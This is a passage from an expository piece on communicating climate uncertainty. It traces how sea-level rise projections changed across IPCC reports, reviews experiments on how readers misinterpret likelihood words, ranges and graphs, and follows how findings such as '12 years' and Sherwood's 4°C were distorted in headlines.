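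The next assessment, in 2013, looked like a sudden worsening to people who remembered only "59 cm". Its likely range reached 98 cm by 2100, according to *Public understanding of climate change-related sea-level rise*, a study of New Zealanders. Live Science's *Rough Waters Ahead* said the report "ups" the projections, but quoted Chris Little, a contributing author, warning that new emissions scenarios and other changes made the two reports hard to compare. Part of the increase came from including faster ice flow, for which the 2007 report had allowed up to 20 cm. That allowance, plus about 5 cm for the extra years to 2100, accounts for more than half of the 39 cm difference.

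### A metre from Antarctica

After 2013, researchers tried to calculate what the IPCC had left out. In *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise*, DeConto and Pollard (2016) first looked at the period between 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when temperatures were at most about 2°C warmer than before industrialisation but the sea stood 6 to 9 metres higher than today. Existing ice-sheet models simulated too little melting in Antarctica to explain this. DeConto and Pollard's model matched the evidence much better after they added two processes: meltwater splitting ice shelves and ice cliffs collapsing.

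They applied it to the future under RCP8.5. With their standard settings, Antarctica added 77 cm to sea level by 2100. They also ran many versions with different settings and kept those that reproduced sea levels in two past warm periods. These gave 105 cm, plus or minus 30 cm, and correcting the ocean temperatures raised the figure to 114 cm. Under RCP2.6, a low scenario, the contribution was between almost nothing and 16 cm.

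The 105 cm figure depended heavily on how much Antarctica had raised the sea about three million years ago, which is poorly known. It assumed a rise of at least 10 metres. With a minimum of 5 metres, the same model gave 64 cm, according to a comparison in *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms*. The medians from other studies in that comparison ranged from 2 to 12 cm. The university's press release was headlined *Sea-level rise could nearly double over earlier estimates in next 100 years* (2016).

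Later work lowered the estimate. McSweeney (2019), in *Studies shed new light on Antarctica’s future contribution to sea level rise*, reported that, according to new research, the metre from Antarctica was likely an "overestimate". In 2021 DeConto, Pollard and colleagues published a revised version of their model. The IPCC used it that year in its high-end projections, in which the highest 83rd percentile for Antarctica was 56 cm by 2100, even under very high emissions. The revised model therefore gave at most about a one-in-six chance of exceeding 56 cm, which is well below the central estimate from 2016.

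The revision did not remove the danger, because the medium scenario of 2026 has a median warming of 2.9°C. According to *Catastrophic Irreversible Rates of Sea-level Rise from Antarctica*, by the campaign group ICCI, Antarctica adds about 8 or 9 cm to sea level by 2100 with warming of 1.5°C to 2°C, but at 3°C its ice loss speeds up and raises the sea by about 5 mm a year, more than the current rise from all causes together.

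### Two metres from 22 experts

Researchers can also ask specialists to estimate what models handle badly. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, questioned 22 glaciologists at workshops in the United States and Britain. Each gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for snowfall, surface melting and ice discharge on each ice sheet, with warming of either 2°C or 5°C by 2100. They also answered 16 questions about glaciers. The organisers already knew the answers, and gave more weight to experts whose ranges were both accurate and narrow.

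The organisers also asked about links between the processes, such as how likely melting in Greenland was to exceed its 95th percentile if ice discharge there had already done so. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) explain in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* that the answer would be 5% if the two were independent, but may be much higher. Including such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

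With 5°C of warming, the 95th percentile of total sea-level rise by 2100, including thermal expansion and glaciers, was above 2 metres, which means the chance of exceeding 2 metres was more than one in 20. The University of Bristol's press release, *Expert judgement provides better understanding of the effect of melting ice sheets* (2019), called this "a small but meaningful probability" and described the 5°C path as roughly "business as usual". GlobalMass, Bamber's research project, collected the resulting headlines, including New Scientist's "Sea level rise could hit 2 metres by 2100 – much worse than feared" and The Independent's "may rise more than two metres". Neither headline gave the probability or the amount of warming. Warming of 5°C now looks very unlikely, since the 95th percentile is 4.4°C even under the 2026 High scenario.

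The experts' distribution is also less reliable than it looks. Glaciologists who do well on questions with known answers show that they can judge the limits of their own knowledge, but those questions could not test whether anyone can foresee an ice sheet's collapse.

### The Sixth Assessment's separate line

In 2021 the IPCC stopped trying to include everything in one range of sea level rise. Its likely range for each scenario covered only processes that it could project with at least medium confidence. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports the IPCC's projected rise by 2100, compared with 1995–2014, as 32 to 61 cm under SSP1-2.6 (median 44 cm) and 55 to 90 cm under SSP3-7.0 (median 68 cm).

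Beside these ranges the IPCC showed a "low-likelihood, high-impact" line for SSP5-8.5, which reaches 161 cm in 2100. To draw it, the IPCC took the 83rd percentile from each of its sources, which were the usual models, the revised DeConto and Pollard model and the experts' estimates, and used the highest. The line therefore has a 17% chance of being exceeded only according to the most pessimistic source. The IPCC gave the line low confidence and did not assign it a probability.

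| IPCC report | Range across scenarios | Probability for each scenario's range | Rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 18–59 cm by 2090–2099 | none given | excluded; the text mentions 10–20 cm more, without an upper bound |
| 2013 | 26–98 cm by 2100 | about 66% | partly included; the text says a collapse could add several tenths of a metre |
| 2019 | 29–110 cm by 2100 | 66% | partly included; the text says much higher values are possible |
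| 2021 | 28–101 cm by 2100 | at least 66% | partly included; a separate line reaches 161 cm |

The IPCC found enough research to calculate high-end sea level figures only for SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5, so it had none for the emissions pathways between them, which is where current policies lead. It also could not say how much warming would set off the ice-sheet instabilities.

Journalists and press officers soon turned the line into a new headline number. The IPCC's summary rounded it up to "approaching 2 m by 2100", with low confidence. Monash University's *Antarctica is giving us a warning of sea level rise* (2026) cited IPCC reports for its statement that a rise "exceeding two metres" could not be ruled out. Xinhua's *Antarctica offers 30-50 year window to plan for sea level rise* (2026) then wrote that, according to the IPCC, sea levels "could rise by more than 2 meters". A rise above 2 metres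 has some support, since the experts' 95th percentile was that high, but the two articles did not fully convey either the low confidence or the SSP5-8.5 condition.

### Estimates from 2026

The study that Monash and Xinhua were reporting, McCormack and colleagues (2026), was instead about predictability. It found that the rate at which Antarctica was raising the sea in 2025 strongly predicts the rate for the next several decades. This held in all the models behind the IPCC's projections, including the high-impact ones, and for every emissions path. The predictability declines later in the century. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Reservoir time*, had a headline with the opposite lesson from Xinhua's, that the study "rules out IPCC worst case scenario for Arctic ice loss". That headline names the wrong pole, and the worst case is for 2100, beyond the 30 to 50 years for which the study found good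 predictability.

The finding is useful only if models reproduce today's ice loss, and many do not. UC Irvine's *Melting of Antarctica’s Thwaites Glacier worse than thought* (2026) describes a model that lets seawater reach several kilometres under the glacier, as satellites have observed. The model matches the glacier's past changes better than earlier models and doubles its projected contribution to sea level by 2100, to as much as 3 cm without further warming. SciTechDaily's *Antarctica’s “Doomsday Glacier” Could Raise Sea Levels* (2026) put "Twice As Much as Scientists Feared" in its headline. An increase of about 1.5 cm is small compared with the IPCC's ranges, but it came entirely from a process that earlier models omitted.

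Lin (2026), in *Committed Antarctic Ice Sheet mass loss*, used AI to imitate ice-sheet models and kept only the projections consistent with satellite measurements since 2002. In these projections, Antarctica adds up to 25 cm to sea level by 2100 under very high emissions. Lin cautions that the AI could not account for processes missing from the simulations it was trained on, such as how ice cracks.

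*Modeling the Sea-Level Change from U.S. Vehicle Emissions* (2026) projects a total rise of 91 cm by 2100 above the 1850–1900 level, with a 95% interval of 43 to 179 cm. The Environmental Protection Agency's model gives 94 cm, with an interval of 60 to 158 cm. The central estimates differ by 3 cm and the upper ends by 21 cm, so the choice of model matters more to a planner who needs the upper end. Xinhua's *Australian-led team submits Antarctic ice-sheet projections for global sea-level estimates* (2026) reports that an international team has submitted new Antarctic simulations for the next IPCC assessment, with full results due in 2027.

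### What planners did with the high end

Kopp and colleagues checked how national and regional assessments had used the IPCC's 2013 report. The report's "likely" range was meant to cover about 66% of the probability, although its ends came from the 5th and 95th percentiles of model results. Of five assessments written without an IPCC author's guidance, four treated the range as covering 90%, and none used the intended meaning. Under the 90% reading, the chance of exceeding the top of the range is about one in 20, instead of the intended chance of about one in six. Four of the five assessments considered an Antarctic collapse, but only one did so because of the IPCC's caveat.

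Several of these researchers helped write the 2021 chapter whose format they recommend, so they are not neutral judges of it. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the separate line leads to better decisions.

Some American planners had already adopted a similar approach. California's 2018 guidance recommended the 83rd percentile for projects that could tolerate some risk, and an extreme level called H++, to which it assigned no probability, for those that could tolerate almost none. H++ was based on the US government's estimate that the highest plausible global rise by 2100 was 2.5 metres. In 2022 the government lowered that estimate to 2 metres because of the Sixth Assessment. New Jersey instead combined several distributions and gave levels with, for example, a "less than 17%" chance of being exceeded.

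The formula for the best single number requires one agreed distribution, so a planner can't simply put the high-end line into it. Suppose a city would lose about five times as much for each centimetre it under-prepares as for each centimetre it over-prepares. It should build for the 83rd percentile, but under SSP5-8.5 that percentile is 101 cm using the processes the IPCC trusts and 161 cm using the most pessimistic source.

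The city may not have to choose between them now. It could build a wall for 1 metre on foundations strong enough for 2, and decide in advance at what rate of Antarctic ice loss it would raise the wall. This costs more than an ordinary 1-metre wall, and works only if the warning comes early enough for the city to finish raising it. The predictability that McCormack and colleagues found makes such a warning more plausible, if the models they studied include the processes that matter.

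## How readers interpret ranges, likelihood words and graphs

Specialists mistook the IPCC's 66% range for a 90% range in some national sea-level assessments. The public usually has less training and less time. Psychologists have tested how people interpret accurate statements about the climate, mostly by showing them a sentence or a graph and asking what probability, value or shape it conveys.

### Likelihood words drift towards 50%

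Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of which the researchers had reworded so that each likelihood term appeared equally often. For each sentence, they moved a slider to the probability they thought the IPCC intended and gave the lowest and highest values it might have meant. Some saw only the sentences, some could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside every likelihood word.

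When the sentence included no numbers, participants' median reading of "very likely" was 86%, below the IPCC's minimum of 90%. A quarter of participants put it below 70%. The median for "very unlikely" was 33%, well above the IPCC's maximum of 10% and the same as the median for "unlikely".

The table of definitions helped little. Of the people who could consult it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those who couldn't. Putting numbers in the sentence itself helped more. It cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. It also made people less likely to put the terms in the wrong order, for example by rating something "likely" as more probable than something "very likely". Half the participants still made that kind of mistake at least once.

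In 2014, Budescu and colleagues published a larger survey, conducted in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences. One group had the IPCC's numerical definitions in a separate table, as readers of its reports do, and the other saw the numbers beside the words. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting, says that people in every sample placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, Budescu's employer, reported that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

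| Term | IPCC definition | Correct readings, definitions in a separate table | Correct readings, numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| very unlikely | under 10% | 16% | 32% |
| unlikely | under 33% | 37% | 43% |
| likely | over 66% | 38% | 48% |
| very likely | over 90% | 19% | 37% |

The averages are 27% and 40%. Numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 would match the IPCC's definitions about 22% of the time. Readers given the separate table therefore did only slightly better than chance on this measure, although their errors were far from random.

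Even when the right answer was in the sentence, 60% of answers were wrong. Budescu told SciDev.Net's Verma, Howgego and Padma that some people may have been unable to set aside their own views about the event. Someone who already sees more heatwaves every summer may find it hard to report only what the IPCC meant. If so, the survey measured beliefs about the climate as well as understanding of words. Double negatives can't explain much of the error. They appeared in three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" in the Illinois experiment, such as "very unlikely that hot extremes... will not continue", but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

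Reading "very likely" as 70% makes a projection seem less certain than it is. Under SSP2-4.5, the IPCC's very likely range for late-century warming is 2.1°C to 3.5°C. A reader who makes this mistake thinks the range has a 30% chance of being wrong, three times the IPCC's maximum. If the reader imagines a bell curve, their 90% range would be about 1.7°C to 3.9°C. The same kind of error makes remote dangers seem more likely than they are. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 33% expects a third of such events to happen, when the IPCC means at most a tenth.

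N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no reason to change the reports and told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms at the launch of a recent report and had raised no serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, because people who misread "very likely" as 70% don't know they have misread it. The IPCC's 2021 summary still defined the terms once instead of at each use.

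### Changing the definitions instead of the readers

The IPCC could also redefine its terms to match the way people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived new definitions from the meanings that about 340 Americans in the multi-country survey had given the four terms outside any sentence. They set the boundary between two neighbouring terms at the point where the better description changed from one to the other.

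This method gives ranges of 75% to 100% for "very likely", 40% to 75% for "likely", 15% to 40% for "unlikely", and 0% to 15% for "very unlikely". Ho and colleagues checked these ranges against the answers of British and Australian participants who had read the IPCC's sentences alongside its own definitions. The new ranges matched 50% of the British answers and 45% of the Australian ones, while the IPCC's matched 27% and 25%. The new ranges are slightly wider on average, but random numbers would fall within them only 25% of the time, so their width explains little of the improvement.

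The readers in this test did not understand the terms any better, since only the definitions changed and their answers stayed the same. Readers would also learn less from "very likely" if it covered both a 76% chance and a 94% chance. Budescu's proposal to the IPCC reduces this problem because reports would print a range every time, and authors could narrow it when the evidence allows. For example, if the default for "likely" was 60% to 85%, they could write "likely (65%–75%)".

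Some participants in the Illinois experiment saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's official ones, five percentage points wide beside "very likely" or "very unlikely" and 10 points wide beside the other terms. The ranges they gave in reply fell wholly within the IPCC's definitions 39% of the time, compared with 22% for people who saw the full official ranges. Their best estimates were hardly more accurate, however, so the narrower ranges mainly persuaded people that the writers meant something precise.

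### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared the IPCC's "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 participants in total.

In one study, 481 UK residents saw a graph of how many climate models produced each amount of sea-level rise. They then chose an amount to complete a sentence that began either "It is unlikely" or "There is a small possibility". With "unlikely", 60% chose an amount that no model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Yet when the researchers asked for a percentage, people gave the two phrases similar values, 24% and 19% on average. Most participants understood the graph. The 86% who answered three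 questions about it correctly chose amounts outside the models' range as often as everyone else.

People use "unlikely" for values outside a range. This is related to the extremity effect, in which they use "can" for the top of the range. A scientist who writes that a metre of sea-level rise is "unlikely" may mean that a fifth of the models show it, but readers may conclude that none do.

The same participants imagined a television discussion in which one climate scientist said that a 3°C rise was "unlikely", or that there was "a small possibility" of it. Of those who read "unlikely", 48% said the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". This is probably because people often say "unlikely" in conversation to contradict someone who sounds too sure.

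Another experiment put the phrases into newspaper headlines that began "Climate scientist says". The 414 participants estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree. For a headline about rising temperatures in Australia, estimates were 1.17 standard deviations higher with "a small possibility" than with "unlikely". For a headline about declining rainfall in Africa, the difference was only 0.21. Participants also thought the temperature forecast had more solid evidence behind it when it used "a small possibility", but there was no reliable difference for the rainfall forecast.

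Juanchich and colleagues also tested a numerical version. They told 802 people that the IPCC had made one of four statements about 3°C of global warming:

| Statement | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers who felt it pointed to the warming happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
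| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

The number did about as well as "a small probability", and turning the statement round to use "likely" did not help. The four groups were about equally concerned about the warming, so the wording had changed what people thought of the science without making them more worried. (In a later experiment, "a small probability" did raise concern.)

None of the statements contained any information about agreement, so the question about it had no correct answer. The experiments show that "unlikely" lowers the agreement people perceive, not that the higher figure is more accurate. The effect also depends on what people already believe. In another experiment, with 873 participants, it was clear for a temperature projection that assumed low emissions but disappeared for one that assumed high emissions, where the projected warming exceeded what people expected.

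Wording may still matter when people have to act. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier computer game in which players were less willing to evacuate when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told there was "a small probability" of one. They would reserve "unlikely" for claims that should be dismissed, such as the claim that current climate change is natural.

### Where the truth lies within a range

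A range avoids the ambiguity of likelihood words but leaves readers to guess how the probability is spread within it. The May 2026 calculation for the medium scenario has a 90% range of 2.1°C to 3.7°C. A reader who assumes that every value in the range is equally likely would give the top quarter, from 3.3°C to 3.7°C, a chance of about 22.5%. On the lognormal curve that fits the calculation, the chance is about 12%, just over half as much.

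People vary widely in how they interpret a range. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found that people who were better with numbers more often imagined something like a bell curve, and that printing a best estimate with the range encouraged this interpretation. Media reports that quote "2.1°C to 3.7°C" without the best estimate of 2.8°C omit a number that helps readers interpret the range this way.

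The same ambiguity lets people read a range according to their hopes or fears. In *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017), Dieckmann and three colleagues found that people's motives and worldviews affected where in a range they thought the true value probably lay. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. Two readers can therefore accept the same range but expect different outcomes, one near the bottom and the other near the top.

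Writers can also push readers towards one end of a range. *Framing Climate Uncertainty* (Kause, Townsend and Gaissmaier, 2019) used a projection that gave an eight-in-ten chance of winter rain and snow in London increasing by between 3% and 33%, with 15% the most likely figure. The 385 participants read either that the increase could be "as much as" 33% or that it was "very unlikely" to be more than 33%. Both phrases refer to the top of the range, but people who read "as much as" judged the change to be more severe.

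If emissions follow the medium scenario, a forecast of 2.1°C to 3.7°C has a 90% chance of being right. A narrower forecast from the same curve, 2.5°C to 3.1°C, has a chance of only about 50%. Yet the wider range makes the forecaster sound less knowledgeable. In *Climate Scientists' Wide Prediction Intervals...* (2019), Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues reported that people see wide ranges as less certain than narrow ones.

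Readers have some reason to distrust wide ranges, because a range can be certain to contain the truth and still be useless. A forecast of 0°C to 10°C of warming would almost never be wrong, but it would help nobody. Yet readers who treat width as a sign of ignorance will prefer forecasters who give narrow ranges and are wrong more often. The IPCC can't solve this by stating a higher probability, because that would require a wider range unless the evidence changed.

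### Bands, lines and scenarios

Graphs of climate projections usually show a line for each emissions scenario with a shaded band around it. The lines differ because people might emit more or less, and each band shows how the climate might respond to those emissions. McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti reported in *The unseen uncertainties in climate change* (2015) that readers of such an IPCC graph confused the spread between scenarios with the spread between models.

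The gap between the IPCC's lowest and highest best estimates of warming, 1.4°C and 4.4°C, comes mostly from different assumptions about emissions. A reader who mistakenly blames the models for it will conclude that scientists can't tell mild warming from severe warming.

A band also hides how the individual models are arranged inside it. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, compared bands with lines for individual models. They recruited 480 Americans, roughly representative of the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 440. Some saw 22 model lines, and others saw nine lines chosen to represent the 22. The rest saw a central line and a band covering 95% of the results, with or without a darker band for the middle 50%.

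The researchers used real results from 22 models, along with three artificial sets, of which one was evenly spread, one followed a bell curve and one had two clusters. Participants picked the shape that best matched the whole graph, then the one that best matched its final year, 2099. They also chose which of two high points was a realistic upper limit.

People who saw all 22 lines usually did better. For the evenly spread set, they were 64 percentage points more likely to identify the overall shape than people who saw the double band. Bands made people more inclined to see a bell curve where there was none, and also worse at recognising a real one. Nine lines gave some of the same advantage as 22, but were less reliable for the evenly spread and clustered sets.

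Part of this advantage may come from the test's design. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the answer options for the overall shape were drawings of lines, so people who had been looking at lines could match the options to what they had seen. The options for 2099 were rows of points, and the advantage of lines was smaller and less certain for that question.

The question about upper limits gave a clearer result. People who saw lines were much more likely to choose the higher point, at or above the hottest model's projection, while those who saw a band tended to choose the lower one. Both groups seem to have treated the edge of what was drawn as the limit of what could happen. This is a mistake with a 95% band, which is designed to leave out one result in 20.

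Drawing models as lines also affects how people read a graph. If every line has the same thickness, the "hot models" get as much visual weight as models that reproduce past temperatures well. In a second experiment, with 900 recruits and 796 usable sets of answers, Zou and colleagues made isolated lines thinner or fainter and crowded ones bolder. Neither change harmed people's ability to recognise the distribution. Thinning the isolated lines had no consistent effect on the upper limit people chose, but fading them did. For the two-cluster set, fading them to about a quarter of full opacity reduced the probability of choosing the higher limit by 23 percentage points. Fading them further had a smaller and less certain effect.

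Only 2% of participants said they couldn't see the faintest lines, so most apparently saw the outliers and discounted them. A designer could also fade the lines of models that perform poorly, but the researchers didn't test this. They faded lines according to how isolated they were.

### Remedies with evidence behind them

*Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) draws on 17 earlier reviews of research on communicating risk. Twelve dealt only with health, and most of the underlying studies came from North America and Europe. Numbers generally worked better than words, but some reviews recommended using both because readers differ in how comfortable they are with numbers.

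Chances are easier to compare when the denominators match, as in 10 in 100 and 5 in 100 rather than 1 in 10 and 1 in 20. Those are the chances of exceeding 3.5°C and 3.7°C under the medium scenario. Several reviews found that icon arrays, grids of small symbols with some coloured in, also improved understanding. An array for the same scenario could colour two of 100 symbols to show the chance of 4°C or more. Craig and colleagues suggest icon arrays for climate reports, but communicators rarely use them for projections. The reviews barely covered the shaded line graphs that climate scientists do use.

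Adding more probabilities can also put readers off. Craig's team cites a study of people in UK organisations that deal with climate issues, in which 79% said probability estimates made maps harder to understand and 46% said the same of graphs. Readers' preferences are not a reliable basis for choosing a format, since people sometimes prefer one they understand less well.

The evidence for each change differs in kind:

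| Change | Tested or recommended | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| Print the number beside the likelihood word | tested in 24 countries; correct readings rose from 27% to 40% | single sentences |
| Redefine likelihood words to match ordinary use | tested against existing answers, not with new readers | single sentences |
| Replace "unlikely" with "a small probability" or similar | tested in the UK; people perceived more scientific agreement | single sentences and headlines |
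| Draw separate model lines instead of a band | tested in the US; people recognised the distribution better | graphs |
| Use matching denominators or icon arrays | tested mainly on health risks; recommended for climate | mostly medical information |
| Explain where the uncertainty comes from | recommended by Budescu and colleagues; not part of their experiment | nothing |

Most people encounter projections in headlines, but only the Juanchich team's experiment on "unlikely" used them. It measured readers' impressions of agreement and evidence, not whether they understood the probability. Budescu's surveys used IPCC sentences that were not much longer than some headlines. Unlike people scrolling through the news, though, participants read them slowly, one at a time, with instructions to work out what the IPCC authors meant.

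A phrase like "10–33% probability" or "2.8°C, give or take a degree" would fit in a headline, but none of these experiments tested a headline that combined a best estimate, a range and the probability of that range.

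## How a finding changes between the paper and the headline

Psychologists usually test readers on wording close to the IPCC's own, but most people see a finding after press officers, journalists and campaigners have reworded it. Rewording can change a finding a lot. For example, one finding in the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming became the slogan that the world had "12 years" left.

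### From model pathways to a slogan

The finding came from computer models of the economy and energy use. Researchers had used them to work out pathways for cutting emissions fast enough to keep warming to 1.5°C, or to exceed it by less than 0.1°C. In the middle half of these pathways, carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 were 40% to 60% below their 2010 level. Following such a pathway would give between a one in two and a two in three chance of staying below 1.5°C, as the IPCC lead author Myles Allen (2019) explained in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*.

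Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018) drafted the summary for policymakers of the *Special Report*, and the IPCC (2018) issued a press release on 8 October. The same day, the Guardian published an article by Watts (2018), *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN*. By 2019, school strikers and supporters of the Green New Deal, a proposed American climate and jobs programme, were repeating the number, according to Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* The wording changed at each stage:

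| Stage | Wording | What the wording left out |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for policymakers | in model pathways, emissions "decline by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 (40–60% interquartile range)" | the pathways' chance of success |
| Press release | emissions "would need to fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030" | also the range and the words "in model pathways" |
| Headline | "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe" | also the 45% cut and the 1.5°C limit |
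| Slogan | the world has 12 years left to avoid disastrous climate change | also the word "limit", which allowed for partial success |

The summary described the results of a set of model runs, and the press release turned them into a requirement. But the range shows that 45% was not the minimum cut needed, since a quarter of the pathways met the temperature limit with cuts of less than 40%. Lack of space can't fully explain why the range disappeared, because the IPCC (2018) kept it in a condensed list of headline statements.

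In other respects the press release was restrained. It made clear that the cut was for limiting warming to 1.5°C, and it quoted a senior IPCC scientist, Hans-Otto Pörtner, as saying that "every extra bit of warming matters", which implies that harm increases steadily rather than suddenly at some threshold. It did not mention 12 years, and the closest it came to a deadline was a comment by another senior scientist, Debra Roberts, that the next few years were "probably the most important in our history".

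Journalists calculated the number of years left until 2030. In his opening sentence, Watts was more careful than the headline, naming the 1.5°C limit and explaining that another half a degree would significantly worsen the risks of drought, floods and extreme heat. Carbon Pulse's *IPCC issues sternest warning yet on need for major emission cuts* (2018) reported that the world "must cut" emissions by 45% to "stand a chance" of meeting the limit, although some pathways meet it with smaller cuts. Carbon Brief found another outlet giving the world "barely 10 years".

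### Three ways to arrive at 12

Researchers disagree about which finding the slogan came from. Painter and colleagues trace it to the 45% cut by 2030. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) trace it to a different statement in the same summary, that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 (12 to 34 years after 2018) if it continued at the current rate.

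If Asayama and colleagues are right, "12 years" comes from the early end of a range, like the 2025 date in the Atlantic circulation headlines. The chance of reaching 1.5°C before 2030 was at most about one in six, assuming the probability outside the likely range is split evenly between its two ends. Allen's best estimate was around 2040, which would have made the slogan "22 years". Watts's opening sentence fits the emissions explanation better, because it described the time left to keep warming to 1.5°C.

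A similar figure follows from the carbon budget, the carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen level. The summary put the remaining budget at 580 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C, and 420 billion for a 66% chance. People were emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, so the two budgets would have lasted about 14 and 10 years. With another measure of global temperature, they would have lasted about 18 and 14 years. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could add or subtract nearly 10 years.

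Countdown clocks hide the uncertainty in carbon budgets. *The climate emergency* (Hayes, 2021) quotes one that showed 6 years, 333 days, 18 hours, 52 minutes and 25 seconds left. It would reach zero around the start of 2028, when the 420-billion-tonne carbon budget would run out at the 2018 emissions rate, but that date was uncertain by about a decade.

None of these calculations gave governments 12 years before they had to act. Suppose that emissions had started to fall in a straight line at the beginning of 2018, from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero after T years. The total would be the area of a triangle:

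42 × T / 2 = 580

This gives a T of about 28 years, with emissions 43% lower after the first 12. If emissions had instead stayed at 42 billion tonnes for 12 years, only 76 billion tonnes of the budget would have been left, and emissions would have had to reach zero in less than four years. (Removing carbon dioxide from the air would allow more time.)

### Objections to the deadline, and a defence

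Allen, who had blamed journalists for the 11°C headlines in 2005, objected to both meanings people gave the slogan. Some took it to mean that climate chaos would begin in 2030. Allen replied that even if warming reached 1.5°C by then, the extra quarter of a degree would not "feel like Armageddon" to most of the teenagers on strike, and he asked what they would think then. Others took it to mean that people had 12 years to act. Allen answered that they had to act immediately, and that missing the 2030 target would not mean the battle was lost. Each further year without cuts would add about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for today's teenagers to remove later, which he estimated would cost £8 trillion.

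Asayama and colleagues worried more about politics. If people expect a disaster by a certain date and it does not happen, they may stop believing climate scientists. Governments under pressure from a deadline may look for ways to extend it. They could let warming exceed 1.5°C temporarily and promise to reverse it, or reflect sunlight to cool the planet, which would give them more time without reducing emissions. Focusing on a single date can draw attention away from other aims, such as fairness. Talk of an emergency could help justify authoritarian government.

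The group acknowledged that the deadline had increased the sense of urgency, citing the youth movement as evidence. It still wanted the IPCC to challenge the slogan openly, because silence looked like endorsement. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) describes a similar argument from *Scientific American*, that the deadline frightens people into feeling powerless and gives sceptics an easy target if 2030 passes without catastrophe. These are mostly predictions about how people will react. Asayama and colleagues cite psychological research on how people behave when time is short, but they did not measure responses to the 12-year deadline.

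Supporters of deadlines argue that governments can't plan without dates. The climate blog HotWhopper (2019) adds that near deadlines work better than distant ones, and that if the world misses one, governments are at fault, not the scientists who warned them. The blogger would rather people attacked scientists because the world did not end than for letting it end. Wagner and Samaras called the 12-year deadline "entirely wrong, and oh so right".

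Some scientists use the word "deadline" themselves. In a University of Oxford news item, Henk Dijkstra of Utrecht University said that there are "strict deadlines for taking climate action". He and his colleagues had looked for the latest year in which the world could begin strong emissions cuts and still meet a given temperature target. Such a date makes sense because the researchers specify the target and how fast emissions fall once the cuts begin. Carbon budget calculations work the same way.

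The objections therefore apply less to dates in general than to a date without its conditions. "Halve emissions by 2030 for an even chance of 1.5°C, says UN" is only one word longer than the Guardian's headline. It still omits the range, but readers could not take it to mean that the world will end in 2030 or that they can wait until then. (Allen describes the cut as roughly half of present emissions, since emissions had grown since 2010.)

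### Four degrees from a study of clouds

Journalists derived the 12-year deadline from a press release that did not contain it, but in another case the press release itself introduced the exaggeration. In January 2014, Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales and his colleagues published a study in *Nature* of how air mixing in the lower atmosphere affects low clouds. They concluded that the observations, taken at face value, pointed to a most likely climate sensitivity of around 4°C and a minimum of around 3°C. Physics Today's *Future climate warming “relatively severe”—or “vastly worse than previously thought”?* (2014) compares the paper with the coverage.

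The release on EurekAlert!, a news service for research institutions, announced that the scientists had solved a cloud mystery and carried the headline "Global temperatures to rise at least 4 °C by 2100". Its first sentence said that warming could exceed 8°C by 2200 if people did not reduce emissions. The paper contained no such statements.

The paper's 4°C was a climate sensitivity, which is not tied to a date or an emissions path, but the release presented it as warming by 2100. The release also turned the most likely value into a minimum, although the paper's lower limit was 3°C. Warming of 4°C by 2100 was a reasonable projection for very high emissions, and the IPCC's best estimate for SSP5-8.5 is 4.4°C even with a sensitivity of 3°C. But the release's headline did not mention emissions.

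The Times of India repeated the release's opening sentence. Slate's headline was "Climate change vastly worse than previously thought", and the Huffington Post's included "catastrophic rather than simply dangerous", a phrase from Sherwood's interview with the Guardian. He also told National Geographic that the changes would take the Earth "back to the climate of the dinosaurs or worse". Sherwood accepted that his team could not definitively rule out smaller temperature rises, though he thought believing in them required "a lot of faith".

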